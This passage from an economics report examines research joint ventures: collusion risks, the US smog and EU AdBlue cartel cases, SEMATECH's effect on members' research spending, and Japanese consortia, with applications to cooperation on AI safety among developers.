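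They also expect ventures to form mainly between firms with competing products. Firms whose products complement each other, such as makers of printers and ink, gain from each other's progress and may share results without a formal venture.

The evidence on whether firms of similar size join together is mixed. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, American firms can register joint research with the authorities in return for lighter antitrust penalties. Röller, Tombak and Siebert used data on these ventures and found that firms of fairly similar size tended to join together, according to Barba Navaretti and colleagues. Barba Navaretti and colleagues studied ventures in Eureka, a European programme for joint research. Partners there mostly made competing products and often differed greatly in size, though somewhat less than firms that did not cooperate. Eureka's entry criteria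 may account for part of the difference.

In practice, ventures rarely include every firm in their industry. Atallah cites a study by Combs of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which did. This fits the models but can't show which of them is right, because records of a venture list its members, not the firms that it rejected or that chose to stay out. A venture with half the industry could reflect exclusion, free riding or a lack of interest. Atallah also cites Peck's observation that industry-wide ventures generally deal with regulatory problems. Safety research may be closer to that work than to research on cutting costs.

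### Open access to safety research

If several AI developers share their safety methods and publish them, a developer outside the group can adopt the methods and spend what it saves on making its models more capable, much as C came out ahead of A and B. Its advantage is limited because it would still need enough safety staff to use the methods. Members might also be glad for the outsider to use them, if an accident at one company would damage the whole industry.

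A closed group can raise outsiders' costs without making anyone safer. If large customers or regulators start to expect a particular safety test that only members have, an outsider has to build its own version or lose business. This concern applies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, because smaller developers may have to meet expectations that its members helped to set.

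The case for open access is strongest for methods that already exist, since another developer can use them without taking anything away from the first. Publishing them also prevents members from using access to harm rivals. The main argument against open access is that firms may not do the research if latecomers can use the results for free. Visa made a similar argument when it refused to admit the owner of the rival Discover card, saying that its membership rules protected its past investment in the network. Yi notes that some antitrust scholars favour charging latecomers a fee to compensate the early members.

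The three-firm example suggests a compromise in which any firm can join by contributing its own discovery. All three then earn 380 each, and buyers gain more as well, than if A and B publish everything and C contributes nothing. In that case A and B earn 272 each, the same as if they had never shared. For AI safety, the compromise would mean admitting any developer that contributes research, staff or money on the same terms, with lower fees for small companies. Members would still need a way to check contributions. Some material, such as the shared library of prompts that get past models' safeguards, should stay restricted because of the risk of theft.

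## Collusion through joint research

The models so far assume that firms in a joint venture still compete for customers. But staff who meet every month to plan research can also discuss prices, or agree to hold back an improvement that would force all the firms to spend more. Price agreements make buyers pay more for existing products, while agreements to hold back improvements keep better products off the market, often without any price change that an outsider could notice.

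### How a joint venture can support high prices

Rivals can't enforce a price agreement in court, so it lasts only if each finds keeping it more profitable than breaking it. Firms A and B from the earlier example have unit costs of 40 and face a price of 100 minus total sales. When they compete, each sells 20 units and earns 400. If both cut back to 15, the price rises to 70 and each earns 450. But while B sells 15, A can sell 22.5 and earn about 506. Once B notices, the two go back to competing, and A earns 400 in every later period.

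Call these profits π_C for keeping the agreement, π_D for cheating and π_N for competing. The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 earned next period. Keeping the agreement pays if

π_C / (1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

In the example, δ must be at least 0.53. Firms may fall short of that if they are impatient, if cheating takes a long time to detect, or if the market may soon disappear.

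Stephen Martin added a research joint venture to this calculation in 1995. As Cabral (2000), in *R&D cooperation and product market competition*, explains, the members in Martin's model can punish cheating on prices by ending their joint research as well. Suppose the venture is worth V per period to each member, over and above what it could earn from its own research. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N + V)

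| Value of the venture to each member, per period | Lowest δ that sustains the high price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

Two firms with a discount factor δ of 0.45 would cheat on a simple price agreement. A joint venture worth 19 per period to each, less than 5% of ordinary profit, is enough to stop them.

The threat to end the venture works only if members still expect to gain from it. Once the venture has delivered its results, they have little to lose, however useful those results were. Carrying out the threat also hurts the firm that made it, and a long contract or public funding may keep the research going whatever happens to prices.

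Sharing results can also make members' costs more equal, which Kaz Miyagiwa argued in 2009 makes a price agreement more stable. Suppose A's discovery cuts its unit cost to 34 while B's stays at 40. If they compete, A sells 24 units and B sells 18. If both agree to sell a quarter less, as the equal firms did, A will keep the agreement only if δ is at least 0.60. If A shares the discovery, both have costs of 34 and the minimum δ falls back to 0.53. Without sharing, they could lower the minimum to about 0.54 by giving A a larger quota, but they would have to agree on that quota in secret.

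A joint venture can also make collusion harder. *Joint Venture for Product Innovation and Cartel Stability under Vertical Differentiation* (Iori and Lambertini, 2000) compares two firms that develop products of different quality with two that develop one product together. If both firms sell the same product, one that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes every customer, so collusion requires a δ of at least one half, however low the agreed price is. If the products differ, a small price cut wins fewer customers, and the firms can sustain a price slightly above the competitive level with a lower δ. Martin's result therefore applies better to ventures that cut production costs than to ventures that replace two products with one.

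Cabral found another reason why prices might fall. In Cabral's model, both firms benefit equally from a discovery, and neither can see how hard the other is working on it. A firm that already earns a lot from the old product gains less from a new one. Suppose each firm earns 50 per period now and would earn 55.5 after a discovery, and δ is 0.9. Serious research costs each firm 10 per period and has a 30% chance of success if both firms do it, but only 5% if one does. At current profits, a firm's own effort is worth only 9.4 to it, so neither does serious research. If they lower the price until each earns 49, the effort is worth just over 10 and both do it. They raise the price again once they succeed.

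Competition authorities should consider that remedies for free riding can raise prices. If members can enforce research effort through a contract, they no longer need to keep prices low to motivate themselves, so buyers pay more until the discovery is made.

### Evidence that ventures raise prices

Secret agreements are hard to test for because court records cover only the firms that got caught. In *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?*, Goeree and Helland looked instead at whether firms became less interested in joint ventures when collusion became riskier. Sovinsky published the final version under the same title in 2022. Michelle Goeree and Michelle Sovinsky are the same person, so these are two versions of one study, not independent evidence.

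The study uses a change in American leniency policy, which spares firms from criminal charges if they report a cartel they belong to. In 1993 the Justice Department made this protection automatic for the first firm to come forward before an investigation, and extended it to the firm's employees. The next year it let individuals apply on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. If firms join ventures only for the research, the policy change should not affect whether they join.

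Sovinsky combined financial data on listed companies with records of ventures registered with the US authorities between 1986 and 2001. The data show which of the available ventures each firm joined each year. After the policy change, the probability of joining fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among petroleum refiners. Goeree and Helland had earlier estimated declines of between 27% and 34% for the three industries.

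These are large proportional falls from low starting points. In the broadest computer market, a firm had about a 1.1% chance of joining any particular venture in a given year, and the policy change lowered that by 0.3 percentage points. The estimates for computing range from 21% to 90%, depending on how Sovinsky defines the market.

The timing alone is weak evidence, because other things happened in these industries at about the same time, including the start of the internet boom. The computer and petroleum firms also reacted only after the later reform for individuals. Sovinsky used a different starting date for them than for telecommunications firms, and choosing the date by industry makes it easier to find an effect.

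A more persuasive result is that, before the reform, firms were more likely to join ventures whose members held a large share of the market. After the reform, members' market share made little difference in computer markets, a change that an internet boom would not obviously cause. But long-distance telephone companies still preferred ventures with more market power.

Sovinsky's study shows that some firms probably valued ventures partly as a way to collude, but it can't identify those ventures or show how much they raised prices. Some of the fall may reflect caution about lawful research, since company lawyers may have worried more about meetings with rivals once anyone present could report them.

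Sovinsky also describes a price-fixing case in computer memory chips. Samsung, Hynix, Elpida and Infineon pleaded guilty and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron escaped prosecution by reporting the cartel. These firms had taken part in various joint ventures, including the SEMATECH consortium, to which Micron belonged. That doesn't show that the ventures helped the firms collude, because large chipmakers had many other ways to meet.

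### What market shares can reveal

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used market shares to distinguish ventures that cut costs from ventures that raised prices. Suppose six firms each have a unit cost of 40 and five of them form a venture. In the linear market used so far, the five start with 83% of sales and the price is about 49. The table shows what happens if the venture cuts its members' unit costs to 34, with and without an agreement to limit their output.

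| Situation | Members' share of sales | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the venture | 83% | 49 |
| Research succeeds, members compete | 92% | 44 |
| Research succeeds, members limit output together | 57% | 58 |

When members collude, the outsider sells more, so the members' share falls. Each member still earns 115, compared with 106 if they competed. Buyers are worse off, even though the research succeeds.

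Duso and colleagues applied this test to American ventures registered between 1985 and 1999, comparing members with other listed firms in the same industries. They controlled for each firm's research spending and earlier market share, and added up the effects over three years.

| Type of venture or network | Change in a member's market share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All ventures | +0.2, not statistically significant |
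| Ventures without direct competitors | +3.4 |
| Ventures with direct competitors | −0.2, not statistically significant |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4, not statistically significant |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9, significant only at the 10% level |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 |

A firm's network here means all the direct competitors it meets across its ventures. In 1999, Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors in ventures, but never more than five in one venture, so an authority that examined each venture separately would have underestimated these contacts. Members began to lose market share when their network covered more than about 18% of their competitors, and 198 of the 678 firms in ventures with competitors passed that point at some time. In the published version, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) also find evidence of collusion in large networks.

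The difficulty of managing large groups doesn't seem to explain their loss of market share on its own, because medium and large networks of firms that didn't compete with one another gained share.

Members' share can also fall without collusion. In the earlier example, where A and B shared discoveries and three quarters leaked to C, the two members' share fell from 67% to 63% while buyers gained 274, although no one had colluded. Members could also lose share because they agreed to do less research, which would leave their costs higher than those of outsiders. Duso and colleagues allow for research spending, but this solves only part of the problem, so their test can't fully separate an agreement on prices from an agreement to do less research. The test also can't detect collusion when the savings from research are large enough to keep members' share from falling.

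The 18% figure would be a poor rule for frontier AI. Half of the industries in the study had at least 34 firms, but if six developers compete, working with one rival already connects a firm to 20% of its competitors.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that firms choose their own ventures, because the researcher decides who can cooperate. Suetens (2008) found that participants who cooperated on research were also more likely to collude on prices. This is the most direct evidence that research cooperation can lead to price collusion, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often that happens among companies, where profits are far larger and executives risk prison for fixing prices.

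Together, the studies give reason to worry about ventures that connect many direct competitors, but they don't show that the average joint venture raises prices.

### Products that only a cartel would develop

Banning price agreements can have drawbacks too. *R&D Cooperatives and Market Collusion* (Hinloopen, Smrkolj and Wagener, 2017) extends the 1988 model to firms that invest continuously over time. The two firms always set their research together, and the paper compares firms that then compete for customers with firms that also fix prices. A new technology may start out so expensive that nobody would buy the product, and the firms must decide whether to spend years making it cheaper.

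Suppose a product costs 120 to make and no buyer would pay more than 100, but research could bring the cost down to 40. A and B would then earn a combined 800 per period if they competed, or 900 if they colluded. If future profits are worth ten times one period's profit, competing firms will spend up to 8,000 on the research and colluding firms up to 9,000.

| Total cost of the research | Buyers' gain per period if firms compete | Buyers' gain per period if firms collude |
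|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 800 | 450 |
| 8,500 | 0, because nobody develops the product | 450 |

Hinloopen and colleagues find that colluding firms develop a wider range of technologies, develop them faster and abandon fewer of them. The benefit is most likely in large markets where research is productive. When a ban on collusion stops a product from being developed, the loss is invisible, because no existing product disappears.

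Colluding firms also hold on longer to technologies that will eventually leave the market, which could delay better ones. The result is a reason to doubt that price collusion always harms society, but it is hard for authorities to use because they would have to know that a product would not exist without the cartel, and every cartel has an incentive to claim this. A subsidy could also pay for the research without raising prices.

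### Why firms might hold back innovation

Price collusion can itself slow research. In another version of Cabral's model, an innovation makes a price war less damaging, for example because the firms' products become more different. The threat of a price war then does less to deter cheating.

Suppose each firm earns 100 per period from the old product at the agreed price. A firm that undercut its rival would earn 200 for one period, then nothing in the price war that followed. With the new product, each would earn 110 per period under an agreement and 105 in a price war. Research is free, and the discount factor δ is 0.6. If the new product were certain to arrive next period, a firm that cheated today would gain 100 and lose future profits worth 7.5, so the agreement on the old product's price would collapse at once. The firms do better by limiting their research until the chance of success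 is about 37% per period. Each then expects total discounted profits of 259, compared with at most 173 if they introduced the product as soon as possible.

Firms can have a simpler reason to hold back technology that mainly protects the public. Suppose a cleaner engine costs a carmaker 100 and would win it sales worth 120 from a rival that stayed with the old one. If both adopt it, neither gains customers and each is 100 worse off. The carmakers would like to agree not to adopt it, just as the research cartel in the first example cancelled both projects. Regulation can strengthen this motive, because one firm's success shows that a stricter rule is feasible for all.

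Market shares would provide little evidence of such an agreement, because if every firm keeps the old engine, none need lose sales to another. Most of the people who breathe the dirtier air neither buy nor sell the engines.

### The American smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over joint work on pollution control that had begun in 1953. A 1955 agreement let the carmakers use one another's patents on pollution-control devices without paying royalties. They also exchanged technical information through the association.

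According to the government's complaint, the firms had agreed not to compete in developing or installing these devices, and to introduce them only on a common date. They had also agreed to assess outside inventors' patents jointly, which would make it harder for an inventor to get carmakers to bid against each other.

One of the delays described in the complaint involved a device that returns crankcase fumes to the engine to be burned. The government alleged that in 1961 the firms agreed not to install it outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it on the 1962 models and some were willing to.

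The firms also allegedly agreed in early 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made exhaust controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems. This suggests that the 1967 date was not a technical limit, although the threat of having to buy an outside supplier's device may also have made them work faster.

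The case ended in a settlement in October 1969, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations. The settlement barred the firms from agreeing to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls. It also restricted their exchanges of unpublished technical information and their joint statements to regulators about emission standards, and required them to license the relevant patents to others without royalties. These terms protected independent research but probably also prevented some useful cooperation.

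### The European case on diesel emissions

The European Commission's July 2021 decision concerned Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust, where it turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

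The Commission found that from June 2009 to October 2014 the companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged commercially sensitive information about these plans. Each company could therefore be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, though the technology to do so was available.

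All three companies admitted taking part and settled. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no agreement to fix prices or divide up customers. The Commission did not find that the companies had coordinated on the illegal software that some diesel cars used to cheat in emissions tests.

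The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation raised no concern. They could standardise the filler neck for AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. These projects made the systems easier to build and use, but each company could still decide how thoroughly to clean its cars' exhaust.

The European case is stronger evidence than the American one because the companies admitted the conduct. In both cases, engineers had good reasons to share technical work, and the harm came from agreements about how to use it. Neither case shows how often such collusion happens, since regulators learn of few such agreements and learned of one of these from a member's confession.

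### Signs that a safety venture is holding members back

The same difference matters for AI developers. They might share a filter that blocks dangerous requests and leave each company free to improve it, or they might agree that none of them will release a stricter filter until all are ready. An outsider with access to the agreement, meeting records and test results could look for the following signs.

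| What to check | Sharing a safety method | Agreeing not to exceed a safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the agreement | A method, or a minimum that members may exceed | A maximum, or a date before which nobody may act |
| Information exchanged | Test results, code and reports of failures | Each firm's planned safety level, budget or release date |
| Timing | Each member adopts the method when it is ready | Members that are ready wait for the others |
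| Outside inventions | Each member can buy or license them by itself | Members assess them together and none acts alone |
| Advice to regulators | Members can disagree in public | Members jointly call a stricter rule impossible while their own tests suggest otherwise |

A written maximum on safety levels would be the clearest sign of collusion, but firms that want one are unlikely to write it down. Identical safety levels are much weaker evidence, because firms that use the same method will often get similar results, and each may decide independently to do no more than the law requires. A minimum standard can also become a maximum if members start to treat it as a target.

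Evidence of collusion is stronger when a company could have done better but stopped after talking to its rivals. For example, every member's filter might block 95% of attacks, but one developer has a version that blocks 99% and abandons it a week after a joint meeting. The developer may have a good reason, such as the stricter filter refusing too many harmless requests. If so, the developer's test records should show the problem, ideally from before the meeting.

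## SEMATECH and its members' research spending

Economists have rarely measured how a research consortium affects its members' own research budgets. The best-known attempts concern SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), which 14 American companies founded in 1987 after Japanese chipmakers had taken much of their market. The founders, which included Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, together had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity. They took some of the idea from Japan's joint chip project (Flamm and Wang, 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*).

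SEMATECH had a budget of about $200 million a year. The Defense Department paid half, because it worried about relying on foreign chips for weapons. Each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million would therefore pay 2%, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Firms that joined late also owed dues for the years they had missed, which discouraged them from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded.

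SEMATECH was a shared laboratory but not a research cartel, because it set no limits on members' own research. It also could not sell chips. Members lent it about 60% of its technical staff, typically for two years.

Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement. The members then increased their contributions, and foreign chipmakers joined over the next few years.

### From shared processes to better suppliers

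SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally. It would build a chip plant in Austin, Texas, and use it to develop manufacturing methods that every member could apply. It aimed to narrow the circuit lines on its chips from 0.8 microns to 0.35 microns by the end of 1992, so that more circuitry would fit on each chip.

In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, describes the response in *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). The consortium cut its work on manufacturing methods and paid equipment makers to improve their machines. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, and it was soon using only about 60% of its plant's capacity.

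The supplier study was the immediate reason, but Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, also note that the original aims had proved hard to achieve. Rivalry may have played a part too. A chipmaker's process helps determine its costs, so teaching it to a rival gives up a competitive advantage. A better machine from an outside supplier helps every member without revealing how any of them uses it. Majewski found that consortia of direct competitors were more likely to outsource their joint research, apparently to keep knowledge from leaking between members.

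Working with suppliers made it harder for SEMATECH to limit the benefits to its members. At first, it gave members a year's exclusive access to equipment it had helped develop. But American equipment makers needed customers worldwide to survive, so in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive the equipment first. Suppliers could then also sell to members' Japanese competitors.

SEMATECH also lost some members because of the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three objected to the new direction.

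### The sharing and commitment hypotheses

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways in which SEMATECH might have changed its members' spending.

Under the sharing hypothesis, members use the consortium for work that each would otherwise have done alone, so they spend less. In a simplified version of Irwin and Klenow's formula, a member's effective research is

E = R + uB

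where R is its own research, B is the consortium's budget and u is the amount of the member's own research that each consortium dollar can replace. Suppose B is $200 million and u is 0.25. The member receives the equivalent of $50 million of its own research. If it pays dues of $10 million and wants the same effective research as before, it can cut its own research by $50 million and its total spending by $40 million.

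Under the commitment hypothesis, members pay for research they would otherwise have neglected because too much of it leaks to rivals. This could raise their total research spending by at most the amount of their dues, about $100 million a year for the whole group.

Members might free ride under both hypotheses, and they could leave with two years' notice. Irwin and Klenow therefore thought SEMATECH would need the federal subsidy and exclusive access to equipment under the commitment hypothesis, and the minimum dues under the sharing hypothesis.

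### The estimate of $300 million

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies listed as semiconductor firms, covering 1970 to 1993. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were among them. Companies such as IBM and AT&T were missing because chips were not their main business.

| | Research as a share of sales, before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

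Members' research grew faster than their sales, but non-members' research grew faster still. Some of that difference could come from new firms that did a lot of research from the start. Irwin and Klenow therefore looked at how each firm's spending changed over time, allowing for its age, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales.

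The dollar estimate is based on a cut in research spending equal to 1.4% of sales. In 1991 the six members had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. Without SEMATECH, by this estimate, they would have spent $2.5 billion. The often-quoted cut of $300 million a year therefore covers only six of the 14 members. It also counts their SEMATECH dues as research spending, so the cut in their own laboratories would have been larger.

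Six firms could have saved that much from a $200 million consortium only if each dollar it spent replaced roughly 25 to 33 cents of research at each firm. That rate is high but possible if the firms had been doing much the same work.

The result held when Irwin and Klenow moved the start date a year earlier or later, left out Intel, or measured research against assets instead of sales. They also asked all 14 members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that answered, three said it had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less.

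### How well the estimate holds up

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published figures. They found that two sets of results had swapped labels and that one estimate was wrong by a wide margin. They also found that only 11 of the 71 companies were chipmakers with a broad range of products, as all six members were, and that 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang re-estimated the effect with more suitable comparison firms and then with data up to 1998.

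| Data | Effect on members' research, all firms weighted equally (% of sales) | Larger firms given more weight (% of sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow, as published | −1.04 | −1.53 |
| Same data, recalculated | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Same period, broad and specialised chipmakers only | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| Up to 1998, broad and specialised chipmakers | −3.96 | −2.25 |
| Up to 1998, broad chipmakers only | +1.24 | −2.28 |

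The estimates that give larger firms more weight are all negative. The others range from a large cut to an increase, and most are very imprecise. Flamm and Wang also used a method that avoids a known bias in this kind of calculation, but its margins of error were generally too wide to rule out no effect. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research spending "somewhat", but that the model did not fit the data well. This uncertainty makes a figure as exact as $300 million hard to defend.

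Another problem, which better data on the same firms might not solve, is that firms chose whether to join, and the members were mostly large. Irwin and Klenow's method controls for lasting differences between members and other firms, but not for differences that emerged around the time SEMATECH began. In those years the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and microprocessors became more important relative to memory chips. These changes may have helped members more than other firms.

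Irwin and Klenow's profit figures suggest that research may have become a smaller share of members' sales partly because sales rose, which could happen even if nobody cancelled a project. If members had only saved money on duplicated research, their profits should have risen by as much as their research spending fell, 1 to 2% of sales. The estimated rise was 5 to 7%, and whatever else raised profits may also have raised sales. Intel's success in microprocessors is an obvious candidate, but leaving Intel out did not change the research result.

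### Less duplication or less progress

Research spending can fall without slowing progress. In the report's first example, a single laboratory achieved the same cost reduction with half the research spending. SEMATECH's members had also duplicated work, and told GAO that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. At least eight members adopted SEMATECH's method for calculating the full cost of owning a machine, including the cost of the chips it ruins.

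But weaker rivalry could also have lowered spending, as in the Kamien–Muller–Zang model. Fixed dues stopped members from cutting their contributions to the consortium, but not from doing less research in their own laboratories. Flamm and Wang add that even a joint commitment to research can lower spending when little of the research leaks to rivals, as in the 1988 model. A fall in spending therefore doesn't show that sharing was the only cause.

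Productivity data could help separate these explanations, since cutting duplicated research should not hurt productivity, while weaker research effort should eventually slow its growth. Irwin and Klenow tried this, but their estimates of SEMATECH's effect on annual productivity growth ranged from −0.4 to +5.8 percentage points, with margins of error too wide to distinguish between the explanations.

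Manufacturing data are more encouraging. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) reports figures from the research firm VLSI Research on yield, the percentage of chips that pass their final test on the wafer. American yields rose from 60% in 1987 to 84% in 1991, and Japan's lead shrank from 19 percentage points to 9. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH for the improvement. The figures make a general slowdown in progress unlikely, but they don't compare members with other American firms.

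Sharing can increase research spending. Suppose two firms each need preliminary work costing 60 before they can start their own project, which costs 50 and brings in 100. Neither would start alone, because it would spend 110 to earn 100. If they split the preliminary work, each pays 80 and both go ahead. Total spending rises from nothing to 160, even though no results leak. Flamm and Wang use an example like this to show that Irwin and Klenow's prediction holds only if the consortium's research replaces members' own research. If the two are complements, as the work on absorptive capacity suggests they often are, sharing could raise or lower spending.

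### What members thought they gained

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, instead estimated members' returns on a sample of projects finished by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that members had never tracked these benefits systematically, so the figures they gave were partly guesses. When a company wouldn't guess, the study counted its benefit as zero, which probably made the estimated returns too low. The study did not measure the effect on members' research budgets or the return to society. Because the government paid half the cost, a project that cost $10 million and earned members $7 million would still have been worthwhile for them.

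Members' own assessments varied. When GAO asked in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had reached that point only in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed. Three gave examples of benefits but no overall answer, and Micron, which was leaving, did not reply. Intel reportedly believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Since the least satisfied firms left, later opinions come from members that had gained more.

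Much of the benefit seems to have come through staff whom members lent to SEMATECH. For GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), auditors interviewed executives from seven members. Five said that staff on loan to Austin were the best way to bring technology back to their companies. The executives' companies had adopted methods for testing equipment, designing plants and controlling defects. Five also rated the quality of the staff sent to SEMATECH as high or very high, unlike the early experience at MCC, although they were partly judging their own companies' choices.

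Non-members may have benefited too. In a study of share prices that Flamm and Wang describe, John Horrigan found that SEMATECH's technical announcements strongly raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM. Members that only made chips gained little. He also found some evidence that non-members gained. But executives at ten non-member chipmakers told GAO that they had seen little or no benefit, and most said they had stayed out because their firms were too small to afford the dues.

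### The effect on total effort

The members in the data probably spent somewhat less on research, relative to sales, than they would have without SEMATECH. If the cut was $300 million a year and nobody else changed their plans, the government's $100 million would have offset only a third of it.

That calculation leaves out eight members, as well as non-members and suppliers. Irwin and Klenow could only compare members with other firms, so they would have missed any effect SEMATECH had on non-members' spending. Flamm and Wang found that equipment makers that worked with SEMATECH generally spent more on research, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. If some of the chipmakers' research had moved to their suppliers, the chipmakers' accounts would show a cut even if the work continued.

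Whether effective research rose or fell is still unknown. The only thing Flamm and Wang consider certain is that many members found SEMATECH worth paying for, since they kept paying after the subsidy ended. SEMATECH is also weak evidence about long-term research. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of its research money in the early years went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years.

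## Government-sponsored consortia in Japan and Europe

SEMATECH was a single consortium, so its record can't show which kinds of consortium work best. *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development* (Sakakibara 1999) presents data on 237 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 member companies. Two of these consortia did the most to persuade other governments to sponsor their own.

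### The chip project and the Fifth Generation project

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran both projects. The Very Large-Scale Integration project developed methods for making denser chips, partly because of rumours that IBM was planning a new line of computers. The Fifth Generation project aimed to build a computer that could understand speech and reason. The chip project's budget below comes from METI, as the ministry is now called, and most other details come from Ray's *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (1993).

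| | Chip project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–1979 | 1982–1992, later extended to 1995 |
| Budget | About 73 billion yen | About 54 billion yen by 1992 |
| Government's contribution | 29 billion yen | All of it |
| Members | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, plus two joint ventures among them | The same five firms, plus Oki, Matsushita and Sharp |
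| Place of work | Mostly the members' own laboratories, with a smaller joint one | A central laboratory in Tokyo, plus contracts with members |

Estimates of the government's share of the chip project's funding differ. It was about 40% by METI's figures. The US National Academies put it at 60% and say the firms had to repay the money once they made profits from the technology. Sakakibara puts it at 22% of a much larger budget, which covers work from 1975 to 1985.

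The companies in Japan's VLSI project, a famous example of joint research, did most of their research separately. In the joint laboratory, engineers from all five companies and a state institute worked on basic techniques that everyone needed. Most of the work, including the part closest to products, took place in two other laboratories, one shared by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other by NEC and Toshiba. The project produced more than 1,000 patents, but fewer than 20% of them belonged to more than one company.

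Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and METI counts more than 2.2 trillion yen in sales over five years from products that used the project's results. The project's contribution to these gains is harder to determine. Ray quotes Okimoto's view that the companies would probably have made the same advances without it, but later. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, considers the project a great success but reports that some company insiders think only equipment makers gained. Canon and Nikon supplied equipment to the project and had no access to its results, but they later nearly dominated the world market for machines that print circuits onto chips.

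The Fifth Generation project was much more of a joint effort. 184 researchers, all under 35, worked in its central laboratory over ten years. Ray suggests that firms were happier to cooperate closely because they had fewer trade secrets at stake. They also had less commercial interest in the outcome. MITI had wanted them to match its funding, but they sent only researchers, at the government's expense.

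MITI had promised the finance ministry a machine with 1,000 processors. The project kept to its plan even though other approaches, including neural networks, looked more promising by the mid-1980s. When the laboratory presented its work in 1992, its largest machines had 256 processors, and NEC reportedly kept its logo off the equipment it exhibited. A private laboratory that ICL, Bull and Siemens opened in Munich in 1984 was more flexible, changing direction as its owners' needs changed. It had about 50 researchers and no government money at the start.

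Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government funded the Fifth Generation project as basic research that would benefit the whole world, and never meant it to make Japanese industry more competitive. That is a fair answer to critics who judge the project by its sales, but it doesn't excuse the failure to change course.

### How much membership raised research output

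Governments tend to invite strong firms into consortia, and firms put more effort into projects that look promising. Members may therefore do better than other firms even if the consortium achieves nothing. Economists call this selection, and it is the main difficulty in evaluating public consortia.

Suppose a firm goes from 100 patents a year to 115 after joining a consortium, while a non-member goes from 50 to 55. The growth rates, 15% and 10%, are a better guide to the effect of membership than the patent totals, because the member already had twice as many patents before it joined. Studies with "fixed effects" make this kind of comparison by measuring each firm against its own average.

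*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) examined whether Japanese firms that belonged to more consortia obtained more US patents from 1983 to 1989, controlling for research spending, capital, industry and year. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) covered about 145 consortia from 1980 to 1992 and counted patents only in the technologies each consortium worked on. It compared members with similar non-members before, during and after the project, controlling for research money, earlier patents in the field and membership of overlapping consortia.

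| Outcome | Estimate that also uses differences between firms | Estimate from changes within the same firm |
|---|---|---|
| US patents, per additional consortium (1998) | +2.9% | +2.3% |
| Research spending, per additional consortium (1998) | +1.4% | +0.1%, not statistically significant |
| Patents in the consortium's field, members compared with non-members (2002) | +14% to +74%, depending on the year | About +5% |

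The range in the last row covers a consortium's first year and the next eight. Members were already about 63% ahead in the first year, before joint research could have produced much, so most of that gap must come from the kind of firm that joined. The 5% estimate is far more believable. It is based on US patents, which Japanese firms generally sought only for their better ideas, while the larger figures are based on Japanese applications.

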